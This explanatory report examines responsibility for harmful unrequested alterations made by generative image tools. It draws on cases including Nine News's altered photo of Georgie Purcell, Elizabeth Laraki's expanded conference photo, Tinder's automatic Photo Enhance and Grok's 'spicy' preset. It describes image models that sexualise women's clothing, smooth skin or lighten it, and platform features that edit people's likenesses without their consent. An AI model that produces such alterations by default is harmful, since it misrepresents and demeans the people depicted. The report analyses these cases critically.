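# Who is responsible when an AI image tool's default produces a harmful alteration

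## What is a harmful default, and who takes part in making one?

Companies now build generative AI into ordinary photo editors, which can extend a picture beyond its edges or redraw part of it from a typed request. These tools sometimes change a person's appearance when the user didn't want them to. Suppose a conference organiser has a speaker's headshot that ends at her collar, and he needs a taller picture for a poster. He extends the frame downward, and the tool adds a torso with a plunging neckline, though the speaker wore a buttoned shirt. The organiser is busy, thinks the picture looks fine and sends the poster to print. The designer Elizabeth Laraki reported a similar case in 2024, according to press stories in the AI Incident Database.

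"Default" can mean two things here. A default setting is an option the product's designer chose in advance, such as a pre-ticked box, which applies unless the user changes it. Default behaviour is what a model does about anything the request leaves open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for its models, describes defaults in this second sense as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. A company can switch off a default setting but not default behaviour, because once the organiser has asked for a taller picture, the model has to add something below the collar.

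An unrequested alteration is a change to a depicted person that the user's instruction neither stated nor implied. A request to make a picture taller implies adding clothing of some sort, and a request to move someone to a beach at sunset implies warmer light on the skin, but neither implies a plunging neckline. Researchers who test editing models often use a simpler rule. *TECCI* (2026), a study of difficult image edits, instructs evaluators to count every change that the instruction did not request, whether to the background, the lighting or the face. This rule is easier to apply, but it groups a shifted shadow with a changed nose. Here a harmful default means a default setting or behaviour that leads to an unrequested alteration and so harms the person depicted. Besides sexualised clothing, the alteration may be a removed scar or lighter skin, which *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*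 (2026) found in the output of several editing models.

### The tools from the user's side

Generative expand enlarges a picture by inventing what lies beyond its edges. In Photoshop, the user drags the handles of the crop tool outward, types a description of what should appear and picks from several variations, according to Adobe's *Explore beyond the canvas with Generative Expand*. Photoshop puts the new material on a separate layer. How much the tool must invent depends on how the original photo is framed. T.J. Thomson, who researches visual communication at RMIT University in Australia, explained in 2024 that a photo showing a woman from head to hips gives the tool a dress to continue, while one that stops at the neck or mid-torso leaves far more to invent, and the results can vary dramatically.

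Generative fill does the same inside an area that the user selects. According to Adobe's *How to use Generative Fill in Photoshop*, the user can describe what should go there or leave the box blank and let the software work from the surroundings. A blank box leaves everything to default behaviour. When a Photoshop user complained on Adobe's forum that the blank option had gone (Do, 2026, *Why was the prompt-free Generative Fill workflow removed from Adobe Photoshop*), an Adobe employee replied that it was still there but that some of the available models require a prompt.

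With auto-enhance, the user does even less, pressing one button to get a picture that is supposed to look better. In instruction-based editing, the user describes the change. In Google Photos, for example, people can do this by text or voice and, as Google puts it, "watch the changes appear". The model then produces a new version of the picture, which may differ from the original in places the user never mentioned, including the face.

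### Three situations

Some features run without the user choosing them. In 2025 YouTube applied machine learning to sharpen and clean up some of its short videos. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* pointed out that YouTube altered the videos without notice after creators had uploaded and approved them. The company did not say it was building an opt-out until after weeks of criticism. Phone cameras that automatically smooth faces raise a milder form of the same problem, since the photographer at least sees the result. Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020) advised designers to consider leaving face retouching off by default, because switching it on automatically can suggest to people that their appearance needs adjusting. It also recommends showing clearly when retouching is applied, since people may not know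 the default or may forget which setting is active. Google's *More controls and transparency for your selfies* adds that once retouching is off, it should stay off.

The organiser's case is different because he did start an edit. He wanted to resize a picture, and the tool also generated new content. Real products work this way. In the resize panel of Adobe Express, a design app, the option to expand the image is "enabled and checked by default" if the image qualifies, according to Adobe's *Expand images with generative AI*. Adobe's Photoshop tutorial, *Dream it, type it, see it with Generative Fill*, tells readers to extend the canvas with the crop tool and press Enter, which applies generative expand automatically. Apple pitches its version, Extend, to people who want to straighten a horizon without losing the edges of the photo, 9to5Mac reported.

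A user still has to accept the invented picture before it reaches the public. Adobe Express shows the user a set of results, asks whether to keep or discard them, and offers to duplicate the page so that the original survives. According to Thomson, Adobe's position is that a human has to oversee these features. So the default setting produced the invented torso, and the organiser put it on the poster by clicking to keep it. Whether that click was a real check depends on what he could see and how much he had reason to suspect.

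The remaining situation is a preset whose label barely describes what it does. Google Photos has buttons named "Enhance", "Dynamic" and "AI Enhance". Google's *Edit your photos* says that AI Enhance uses "a combination of different tools" to produce several results, and the user picks one. Engadget's *Google Photos gets new AI features for its 10-year anniversary* reported that those tools include sharpening and object removal. Someone who presses the button hoping for a brighter photo may therefore get one with an object removed.

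When a label is vague, people can reasonably disagree about whether the user requested the alteration. A user who selects "enhance" has asked for an improvement, and the company can say it delivered one, but the word doesn't specify whether that includes smoothing away a scar. In its 2020 guidance, Google objected to "enhancement", "beautification" and "touch up" for a different reason, which was that they imply something is wrong with the face. It renamed its own feature "Face retouching", which has the added advantage of making it clear that the face will change.

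### From model trainer to depicted person

Four parties are involved, from the training of the model to the finished poster. The model trainer is the company that trained the image model. The product designer built the tool around that model and chose its settings. The user runs the tool and decides whether to publish the result. The depicted person is the one in the picture, in this case the speaker.

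| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | The model's behaviour across many test requests, but rarely the final use of a picture | The model's default behaviour, and the settings and advice that tool builders receive | How the model treats faces and bodies before release |
| Product designer | How the model performs inside this tool, and what users complain about | Which model runs, which boxes start out ticked, the labels, limits and previews | The tool's results on the kinds of photo its users bring |
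| User | The original, the result and the purpose of the picture | The request, the choice among variations, the decision to publish | The result against the original, or with the person depicted |
| Depicted person | Usually only the published picture | Usually nothing | Usually nothing until after publication |

The model trainer has the most influence over how the neckline looks but knows the least about where the image will end up. OpenAI concedes that its assistant usually lacks information about the user's full situation, the downstream use and the safeguards outside the model. It also says its spec covers the model and not the entire product. But a trainer can supply default settings too. In OpenAI's *Create image edit*, a reference page for developers, one option controls how much effort the model puts into matching the features of the input image, "especially facial features". On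 the older models that support the option, it defaults to low. A developer who left it unchanged would pass that setting on to every user of the finished tool, and those users might not know it existed.

Trainers also give advice. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells developers to write "change only X", list what must stay the same and inspect identity after an edit. Its sample request for changing a woman's clothes specifies that her face, skin tone and body shape must not change. If part of an image has to remain identical down to the pixel, the guide tells developers to paste the approved edit back into the original. This advice is sensible, but with it OpenAI in effect admits that the model alone does not guarantee an untouched face. Someone else has to make sure the face stays the same, and the obvious candidate is the product designer.

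*Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of previews for cosmetic surgery, gives a rough idea of how much a product designer can achieve without retraining the model. It scored how closely each edited face matched the original, first as the model returned it and then after software had copied original pixels back into the picture. The median score rose from 0.803 to 0.820, a small gain that is partly automatic because the copied pixels are identical to the original. The study also found that FLUX 3, the model with the best score for preserving faces, had mostly returned the photo unchanged when asked for a facelift-style edit, so a high score can reflect a failure to make the edit.

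Copying pixels back would not have helped the speaker, because her photo contained no pixels below the collar. For generative expand, the product designer has other options. Apple lets users extend a photo by at most 25% on each side, 9to5Mac reported, which limits how much the model can invent. A designer can also leave the expand box unticked by default, or show the result large enough for the user to notice the clothes.

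One company may hold two of these roles. Adobe trains the Firefly models and designs Photoshop, so a user who runs generative fill on Firefly deals only with Adobe. According to Adobe's *Edit images with Generative Fill*, the same menu also offers Google's Gemini models and a FLUX model. Choosing one of those brings in a separate model trainer, so two edits that look identical can involve different companies.

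The user sees the result first and often has a good way to check it. In Google Photos, pressing and holding the edited picture shows the original. That comparison is close to ideal for a retouched face but nearly useless for an expanded headshot, because the original has no neckline to compare. The organiser could still have worked out that the tool had invented everything below the collar, and he could have sent the picture to the speaker.

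The speaker controls almost nothing, unless she is also the user, as with a selfie. She did not choose the tool, accept its terms or see the preview. When Adobe launched generative fill as a beta, it warned in its notice, *Generative Fill in Photoshop beta*, that prompts might unintentionally produce offensive images, and it pointed users to a button for reporting them. The speaker would not have had that button, so she would have needed someone else to report the image that way.

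### Cause, blame and compensation

"Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it or who has to pay. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate these senses and a fourth, the duties that come with a role. They also hold that an AI system can cause harm but is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so blame and liability have to fall on people or institutions.

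On their account, someone is a cause of a harm if their contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring it about. The organiser is a cause because he stretched the frame and published the result. So is the trainer of the model that drew the neckline, and so is the product designer if the tool expanded the picture automatically. Even the speaker is a cause, because she sent in a photo that stopped at the collar, though nobody would blame her for that.

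Porter and colleagues propose three further conditions for blame. The person must have been able, in practice, to choose otherwise, must have been in a position to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. The organiser could have discarded the picture, and he looked at it before he sent it, which counts against him. It counts less if the preview was the size of a thumbnail, or if he had no warning that the tool had invented half of the image. The product designer may deserve more of the blame if earlier users had complained about the same thing and the company left the box ticked.

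Porter and colleagues worry that observers will blame the nearest human and look no further. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Their real-world example is the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. The organiser is in an easier position than a driver with seconds to react, because he can hold the poster back until somebody has checked it properly. The comparison still gives us a reason to ask what the companies knew before we decide that he is the one responsible.

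Legal rules determine who must pay compensation, which may not be the party to blame. In the common-law tort of negligence, the person suing must show that the other side breached a duty of care it owed them, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Strict product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that vicarious liability can apply to a party that did nothing to cause the harm.

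Suppose the organiser works for an events company whose managers never saw the poster. The neckline came from the trainer's model. If the organiser noticed it and printed the poster anyway, most of the blame is plausibly his, and if a court found him negligent, his employer could have to pay the damages. Contract law would probably not help the speaker much against the two technology companies, because she had no agreement with either and contractual duties rarely extend to outsiders.

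## What has happened in documented cases, and who was blamed?

### Georgie Purcell and Nine News

The case with the fullest public record involves Georgie Purcell, an Animal Justice Party member of the state parliament of Victoria, Australia. In late January 2024, Nine News Melbourne used a photo of her in a story about duck hunting. RNZ's *Nine apologises for using digitally altered image of Animal Justice Party MP* reports that the original, which had run in the regional newspaper the Bendigo Advertiser, does not show her midriff. Mediaweek's *9News boss apologises to Victorian MP Georgie Purcell after airing gaffe* describes her white dress as having become a white crop top and matching skirt on the evening news. The next day Purcell posted both pictures on social media, pointed out the more revealing outfit and what looked like an enlarged bust, and wrote that she couldn't imagine this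 happening to a male MP.

Nine apologised the same day. Its Melbourne news director, Hugh Nailon, said the graphics department had found the photo online and, as is common practice, resized it to fit the station's format. He said that during the resizing, "the automation by Photoshop" had created an image that didn't match the original. The network said no staff member was behind the alteration, according to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine’s photo-editing excuse*. Adobe replied within hours that any changes to the image "would have required human intervention and approval".

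Nine then gave a more specific account to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. It said someone at Nine had dragged the image downwards with generative expand, and the tool had generated the bare midriff. Waller (2024) quotes the ABC's report in *News Station Blames Photoshop for ‘Sexist’ Edit of Female Politician in Australia*, a post on Adobe's user forum. The tool ran on Adobe's own Firefly model, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, so the dispute over fault involved only Nine and Adobe.

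The two statements appeared to contradict each other, but both can be true. Somebody has to drag the frame and keep one of the results, so a human did intervene and approve. TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* accepted Adobe's reply in that limited sense. But a person can approve a crop top without having asked for one, and Adobe didn't say in that sentence where the crop top came from. The New Daily understood Adobe to mean that Photoshop's generative features could not have made the edit by themselves. An experiment by another newsroom soon made that much stronger claim hard to believe.

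Cam Wilson, a reporter at the Australian news site Crikey, used Photoshop's generative AI to extend photos of three female and three male politicians downwards, with three clicks for each edit. According to Wilson, whom TV Tonight quoted at length, the software suggested more revealing clothes for each of the women but never for the men, whose suits continued. Wilson also tried what appeared to be the same crop of Purcell's photo that Nine had used, and got bikini briefs or tiny shorts. The only photo of a woman that came back with trousers showed the state premier, Jacinta Allan, in a blouse.

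Six politicians are a very small sample, and the crop makes a big difference, as Thomson of RMIT University noted. The experiment also can't establish what happened on Nine's computers. But it does show that the midriff could have appeared without anyone at Nine wanting it, which is the part of Nine's story that people had found least credible.

The enlarged bust is harder to explain. If Nine's copy of the photo included Purcell's whole chest, dragging the frame down would not have changed it. If the copy stopped partway down her chest, the tool had to generate the rest. A reader raised this objection under TV Tonight's article. The site replied that AI had filled in the "midriff and more", and linked to the photo it said Nine had used. That is plausible, but the working file would be better evidence. It might also show whether Nine's employee typed a description and which other variations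 the tool offered.

Purcell accepted the apology and said Nine had treated her with compassion, but The Area News quoted her as telling ABC television, "I'm not sure I buy the AI excuse." She also called for a serious look at whether the law was keeping up. Ed Husic, the federal minister for industry and science, placed the responsibility on companies that use AI, saying that "business needs to do better". On Adobe's forum, Waller wrote that an editor must have approved the picture whichever explanation was right, and another member joked about blaming the car and its manufacturer for a speeding ticket.

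The joke's comparison is inexact because a driver controls a car's speed, while Nine's employee controlled how far the frame stretched but not what Photoshop put there. But the employee could still see the result, as could anyone else at Nine who looked at the graphic before it aired. Nine's account explains how the crop top got into the picture much better than it explains why Nine broadcast it.

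### Elizabeth Laraki's conference photo

The opening example of the organiser's poster resembles the case of Elizabeth Laraki, a product designer who had worked for Google, YouTube and Facebook. In October 2024 she saw her photo in an advertisement for a conference on user experience and AI where she was due to speak. She wondered whether her bra had been showing in her profile picture all along, but when she compared the advertisement with the original, she saw that the edited blouse was open further and revealed a hint of underwear. News18's *'Unbuttoned Blouse, Added Bra'* (2024) reports that the edit had also removed the blouse's pockets.

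Laraki contacted the conference host, who apologised and told her what he had learned. The woman who ran the event's social media had taken a square, cropped version of the photo from the conference website. She needed a taller picture, so she used an AI tool to expand it, and the tool invented the bottom part. The organisers took the posters down.

The employee gave this explanation to the host, who told Laraki, who posted it online. There is little reason to doubt it, since the invented part of the photo was exactly where an expand tool would have had to add something, and Wilson had seen similar results from Photoshop nine months earlier. But nobody publicly identified the tool. The AI Incident Database attributes the system to an "unknown developer" and its use to an "unknown conference employee". Without a product name, no company had to explain the result or say whether it had received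 other complaints.

Laraki attributed the edit to the AI's belief about how women's shirts should look. One person who replied to her post was glad that nobody had actively chosen the edit, and the database's automatic classification lists "AI" as the main cause and the harm as unintentional. The employee probably didn't intend the harm, but that doesn't settle whether the developer knew that its tool did this to women's clothes. Nobody could ask the developer while the tool remained anonymous.

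The mistake looks more avoidable because the employee had started from a crop, and Laraki's uncropped photo still existed and showed the buttons and pockets that the tool got wrong. The organisers could have compared the two pictures, or perhaps used the taller original without AI. But the employee may not have known there was a taller version. If she didn't, she had no obvious reason to distrust a picture that looked natural, and the person best placed to notice the problem was Laraki, who saw it only after publication.

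### Rhiannon Morgan's newsletter photo

It isn't clear what kind of edit altered Rhiannon Morgan's picture. Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister easily. *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported that a picture of her in a workplace newsletter showed smooth skin, without the redness or the hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange images for the newsletter and had not meant to change anyone's appearance.

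Morgan said she did not recognise the person in the photo and that AI could wipe out "the hospital appointments and bullying I've been through" in seconds. Her complaint differs from Purcell's and Laraki's because many people would consider the edited picture flattering. A colleague checking the newsletter for anything embarrassing might have seen nothing wrong with it.

The design app company Canva said that it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into what had happened. It has not confirmed a cause. Its denial would be accurate if a colleague had pressed a retouching button, and the colleague would then be largely responsible. It would also be accurate if a generative tool had redrawn Morgan's skin while moving her to another part of the page. Retouching would then be a side effect of the edit, and the product designer would bear more of the responsibility. Or the alteration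 may have happened in other software before the photo reached Canva. The edit history might show which of these happened, but until someone produces it, we can't tell whether Canva's product was at fault.

Tech Times UK also warned readers to keep Morgan's case separate from BBC Wales tests that asked chatbots to make people with visible differences look "normal". The testers asked for changes to the person, but by all accounts Morgan's colleague did not.

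The journalist Mischa Anouk Smith had a similar experience with a simpler request. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes how the edit also changed her face. She laughed it off at first but later found that it affected how she saw herself. Smith was both the user and the person depicted, so she knew what her face should look like and could decide what to do with the picture, whereas Morgan found out from the newsletter.

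### Features that acted without a request

In the cases described so far, someone started an edit. Platforms have also changed or generated pictures of people without any request from them, and user error can hardly explain those cases.

Tinder's Photo Enhance is the clearest example. The dating company announced it in March 2026 as one of several AI features that would help people present their most authentic selves. According to Tinder's help page, *Photo Enhance*, the feature automatically enhances an eligible profile photo, notifies the user and lets them compare the versions and restore the original. It was therefore on by default for those who had it, and users had to undo any edit they didn't want. Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon*, reported that edits went live before users were aware of them.

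*Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*, published in the Australian LGBTQ+ publication Star Observer, describes how its writer woke up to find a profile photo with waxy skin and a swollen eyelid, above a button marked "Enhanced" that was already switched on. Another Tinder user, Jeni Rubin, saw a notification about the feature when she logged in after a month away. "Those are not my teeth," she said in an interview quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*. *When AI tries to improve us* reports that other users complained the feature had lightened their skin, removed freckles or added teeth to a closed-mouth smile.

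Tinder said it had not designed the feature to change facial features or skin tone, and that an automatic check confirmed the enhanced photo still looked like the user. If the complaints are accurate, the check missed some changes that users noticed immediately, possibly because a check that two photos show the same person can pass a face with new teeth or fewer freckles. Tinder doesn't explain on its help page how strict the check is.

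The company also cited its internal testing, in which more than 90% of people who received an enhanced photo kept it and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate. Those figures are reassuring only if people looked at the enhanced photos. Keeping a photo required no action, so someone who ignored the notification would presumably have kept it too. Even if everyone looked, a rate just under 0.5% could mean almost 5,000 inaccurate portraits per million enhanced, on a service where strangers judge each other by their photos.

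Tinder told users that they were "ultimately responsible" for what they chose to upload. That's a reasonable rule for a photo the user picked, but Rubin's photo showed her own teeth when she uploaded it. Tinder said the feature had affected only a small number of users. According to *When AI tries to improve us*, the company paused the rollout in 13 US states while it reviewed the edits and worked on its safeguards.

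Foley described a similar complaint about Reddit, which had generated AI images from pictures an advertiser had uploaded, and named Amazon as another company whose users were getting AI images they didn't want. An advertiser's upload might show only a product, so the Reddit complaint matters here mainly because the platform generated images without being asked. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* reported that Instagram had done this with a person's face, showing one user AI pictures of himself in an endless maze of mirrors. Other Reddit users at first refused to believe him. He had at some point uploaded selfies to Imagine, Meta's image generator, so Meta could say that he had supplied the photos, but he had not asked for these pictures.

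YouTube's processing of Shorts, its short vertical videos, was subtler. In August 2025 the musician Rick Beato told the BBC that his hair looked strange in one of his videos and that he almost seemed to be wearing makeup. YouTube said it was running an experiment on selected Shorts to reduce blur and noise, and compared this to the processing a modern phone applies when recording. The comparison is weak, because people who film on a phone can see the processed video before they post it.

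### Meta's use of public Instagram photos

In July 2026, Meta made a mistake about whose face users could put into a picture. On 7 July it released Muse Image, an image model built into its Meta AI assistant, which let users include any adult's likeness by mentioning that person's public Instagram account. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* noted that the feature was on by default for public accounts, so anyone who objected had to opt out.

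The person typing the prompt asked for the picture, so this was not strictly an unrequested alteration. However, the person depicted had not agreed to it, and a default setting allowed it without their consent. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the talent agency CAA called for Meta to require affirmative consent. Meta responded that built-in protections would prevent violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. That response addresses the worst pictures but does not resolve the question of consent.

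Reports differ on whether Meta would have told people about pictures of them. Axios and the Identity Theft Resource Center wrote that it did not notify them. According to Android Authority, Meta said creators would have received a notification whenever someone used their profile, but the outlet added that this would not have solved much. People notified afterward would still have lost control of their photo.

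The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members, and everyone else on Instagram, to opt out. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, a Reuters report by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, quotes a union statement that anything short of a clear and conspicuous opt-in was unacceptable. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after the launch, but kept the rest of Muse Image available. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had intended to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". Meta could remove the feature quickly because it ran the model, the app and the accounts. It also had no customer like Nine News to share the blame with.

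### The "spicy" preset in Grok Imagine

A vague preset can do worse than remove an object from a photo. In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, tested Grok Imagine, an image and video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. She asked for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival, picked one and chose the "spicy" preset to turn it into a video. In the video Swift tore off her clothes, although Weatherbed had not asked for nudity.

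xAI could argue that anyone who clicks "spicy" expects something sexual, and that is partly right. A user who selected it and got a video of Swift eating a chilli would be surprised. But the word covers everything from a flirtatious look to nudity, and xAI chose where in that range the result fell. Weatherbed pointed out that the company's own rules for users banned pornographic depictions of real people. It is difficult to hold a user wholly responsible for breaking a rule by pressing a button that the rule's author supplied.

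The test also shows why not every preset should be treated like an automatic edit. Tinder users had made no request, whereas Weatherbed had made a vague one. In the later wave of Grok images that led to lawsuits, users explicitly told the tool to undress someone.

### How the blame fell

| Case | What the user asked for | What changed | Public explanations | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
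| Purcell, 2024 | A photo that fitted the broadcast | Bare midriff, apparently larger bust | Nine blamed Photoshop; Adobe pointed to human approval | Exact edit, and who approved it |
| Laraki, 2024 | A taller photo | Blouse opened, underwear added | Host described an AI expansion and apologised | Which tool |
| Morgan, 2026 | Reportedly, rearranged images | Smooth skin, no redness | Canva denied automatic retouching | Which edit, and in which software |
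| YouTube Shorts, 2025 | Nothing | Sharper, sometimes artificial look | YouTube called it an experiment | How many videos it affected |
| Tinder, 2026 | Nothing | Reported changes to teeth, skin and freckles | Tinder said it had not designed the tool to alter looks | How often it did so |
| Meta, 2026 | A picture using someone's public account | That person's likeness in a new scene | Meta said the feature "missed the mark" | Whether it would have notified them |
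| Grok "spicy", 2025 | A "spicy" video of a celebrity | Nudity | Tester blamed the preset | How often the preset did this |

Porter and colleagues warned that observers tend to blame the nearest human when a larger system fails, but Nine's first statement did the opposite. It blamed "automation" and barely mentioned Nine's own employee. Adobe responded by pointing to the human role. Each company drew attention to the step it did not control. Nine said little about the approval of the picture, and Adobe said little about why its model might put a politician in a crop top.

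This exchange was impossible when a platform had made the edit itself. Tinder could mention the users who kept their enhanced photos, but it could not say that they had started the edit. Meta and Tinder both defended their intentions and then stopped or paused their features, which helps the next person more than an apology for a single picture. Stopping was also easier for them because their users had never requested the features. Adobe could not turn off generative expand without taking it away from everyone who had a good use for it.

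The model trainer was rarely a separate party in these disputes. Adobe, Meta and xAI had trained the models in their own products, and in Laraki's case nobody knew whose model it was. People also complain about the product whose name they can see, and a user of a design app may not know that another company's model generated the image. The lack of complaints about trainers therefore doesn't show that they are rarely at fault.

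Purcell, Laraki and Morgan noticed that something was wrong with their own pictures after other people had published them. They were the people most likely to spot the alteration, but nobody appears to have shown them the pictures before publication.

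## Why do image tools change people in ways nobody asked for?

The photos the model trainer had collected, later adjustments to the model and the product designer's choices all affected what the organiser's tool drew below the speaker's collar. Any of these can lead to an unrequested alteration.

### How a model fills a gap

A picture with a missing part rarely has only one sensible completion. *Probabilistic Semantic Inpainting with Pixel Constrained CNNs* (2018) pointed out that many different fillings can look realistic and agree with the visible pixels. A generative model therefore learns how probable the different fillings are and draws one at random. In words, it samples the missing pixels according to their probability given the visible pixels and any text the user typed. In symbols:

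*m* ~ *p*(*m* | *v*, *t*)

In this formula, *m* stands for the missing pixels, *v* for the visible ones and *t* for the text, which may be empty. The ~ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) applies the same formula, without the text, to gaps in the readings of a particle detector. The formula has no term for what the speaker actually wore, so the clothing affects the result only if it shows in the visible pixels or the user describes it.

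Most current image models are diffusion models or close relatives. Developers add random noise to photos and train a network to remove it. The software can then create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *RePaint* (2022) adapted this method to fill in missing parts of a photo. At every step, the software takes the visible region from the real photo, with a matching amount of noise added, and the missing region from the network's latest output. The network then removes some noise from the combined picture, which makes the new region fit the visible one. Commercial tools may use other procedures, but they also have to fill in the missing region.

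Suppose the organiser uploads a headshot that ends at the collar and leaves the text box empty, and each image the model generates has a 15% chance of showing a plunging neckline. If the tool offers three independently generated images, the chance that at least one shows a plunging neckline is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Two careful users with the same photo can therefore see quite different results. Typing "white shirt, buttoned to the collar" would change these probabilities, but the organiser would only think of doing so if he expected a problem.

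The probabilities come from the training images. *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2023) describes an existing method that gave a black-haired woman blond hair when it filled in the missing part of her photo, in line with a known bias in the dataset of celebrity faces. The researchers' own method made the whole picture fit the visible part better and gave her black hair, so a better procedure can make more use of the evidence in a photo. However, they warned that bias may persist when the visible part contains too little information, and no procedure can recover a shirt button below the photo's bottom edge.

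### What the crop changes

A buttoned shirt and a low neckline may fit the speaker's tight headshot about equally well, so the patterns the tool has learned largely determine which one appears. If the organiser had used a photo that ended at the speaker's waist, the tool would have had to keep the buttons, and a plunging neckline would not have matched them. The tool would only have had to invent a skirt or trousers.

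*Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress* (Thomson, 2024) describes the same effect with Georgie Purcell's photo. Thomson told RMIT that a tight crop could plausibly produce a bare midriff. He published no counts, so his example shows the direction of the crop's effect but not its size.

In a newsroom experiment that Cam Wilson described in Crikey, Photoshop gave the women he tried more revealing clothes but never did so for the men. He installed a fresh copy of Photoshop on a new Adobe account, chose photos taken from similar angles and cropped just below the chest, and left the text box blank. He looked only at the first three options for each picture. The new account makes it unlikely that earlier edits influenced the results, and the blank text box rules out a suggestive request.

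The model had apparently learned different patterns for women and men, and the way the photos were cropped can't be the whole explanation for what it added. Wilson acknowledged that a man's suit jacket nearly always comes with trousers, while a woman's blouse could be worn with a skirt, a dress or trousers. But he also tried men in T-shirts, which go perfectly well with shorts, and Photoshop always gave them jeans or other full-length trousers. Jacinta Allan's professional headshot came back with briefs, which nothing in an ordinary headshot would suggest.

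### Why a request about something else can change a face

Generative expand can keep the original pixels, but many instruction-based editors don't. *SpotEdit* (Qin, Tan et al., 2025) explains that models such as FLUX Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit regenerate the whole picture from random noise, using the original photo as a reference, even if the user wants to change only a small part. If someone asks for a dog to be added beside a woman in a photo, the model therefore redraws her face too, and the new face's accuracy depends on how well the model copies the original.

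Image tools often copy the parts of a picture outside the edit well. Qin and colleagues watched a model add a scarf to a dog and found that areas outside the edit settled early into something close to the original. They used this finding to build a method that detects the settled areas and restores the original image data there. A close copy may be good enough for a wall or a lawn, but people notice small differences in a face they know. Older methods avoid the problem by changing only the area the user marks, which is safer but less convenient than typing a sentence.

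Preserving the face also competes with carrying out the request, producing a realistic picture and making the new parts match the old. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that methods which attach a small trained add-on to the model sometimes kept a stronger likeness, but made the edits worse. A new expression was enough to make people look less like themselves. Errors can also build up over several edits, even small ones, because each edit starts from the previous result.

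The changes also follow patterns. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "human beautification" among the unintended changes its base model made. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors and found that several changed a person's hair colour when asked for a new hairstyle. Nair and colleagues take such overedits as a sign that the models learned spurious correlations. For example, if most training photos of a certain haircut show blond people, a model may learn to associate the cut with blond hair. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis about the training data because Nair and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of edits.

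Telling the model to leave the face alone does not reliably stop it from changing the face. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, the test of previews for cosmetic surgery, every request included instructions to avoid beauty filters, skin smoothing and wrinkle removal, but the editors still changed the upper face when editing other areas. The median colour difference there was 3.14 on a standard scale, and it fell to 0.04 after software pasted the original pixels back. The measure can't distinguish a missing wrinkle from slightly warmer light, and a request for a facelift may make beautification more likely than a request for a dog does.

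Describing the person can help where copying isn't possible. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, adding details such as skin tone and facial structure to the request reduced unwanted changes in apparent race for most of the non-white groups tested. This suggests that the model had been filling in features the original request didn't specify.

### Where a harmful default can enter

#### Training data

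The model trainer chooses which pictures the model learns from. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) covers more than two million generated pictures of everyday activities, objects and jobs, and reports that models repeated and amplified gender stereotypes. Larger models were not noticeably less biased, so a trainer can't assume that a larger model will fix this.

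A Photoshop user commenting on Wilson's article suggested a more specific cause. Adobe trains Firefly on its stock photo library, the user wrote, and stock photos lean towards whatever sells in advertising. This could explain the briefs and bare midriffs, but Adobe would have to examine the library, or train a model on a different selection of photos, to find out.

Filtering can skew the data further. Trainers sometimes use automatic scores to select attractive or high-quality pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) cites earlier research which found that one such scorer, the LAION aesthetic predictor, rates images of women systematically higher than images of men. Keeping only high-scoring pictures may therefore change how the collection represents women and men before training begins.

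#### Tuning towards preferred images

After the main training, companies often adjust a model to make pictures people like. Many use a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an image. PickScore, for example, was trained on data from a web app where anonymous visitors picked their favourites among generated images. If those visitors tended to prefer women in revealing clothes, a model tuned towards PickScore could dress the women on a conference poster that way.

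In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how images change when they are optimized for such scores. They took ordinary requests, such as a photo of a woman holding a phone, and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score, without changing the image model. With PickScore, the share of images that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With two other reward models, more than 80% of the images of Black people ended up classified as white.

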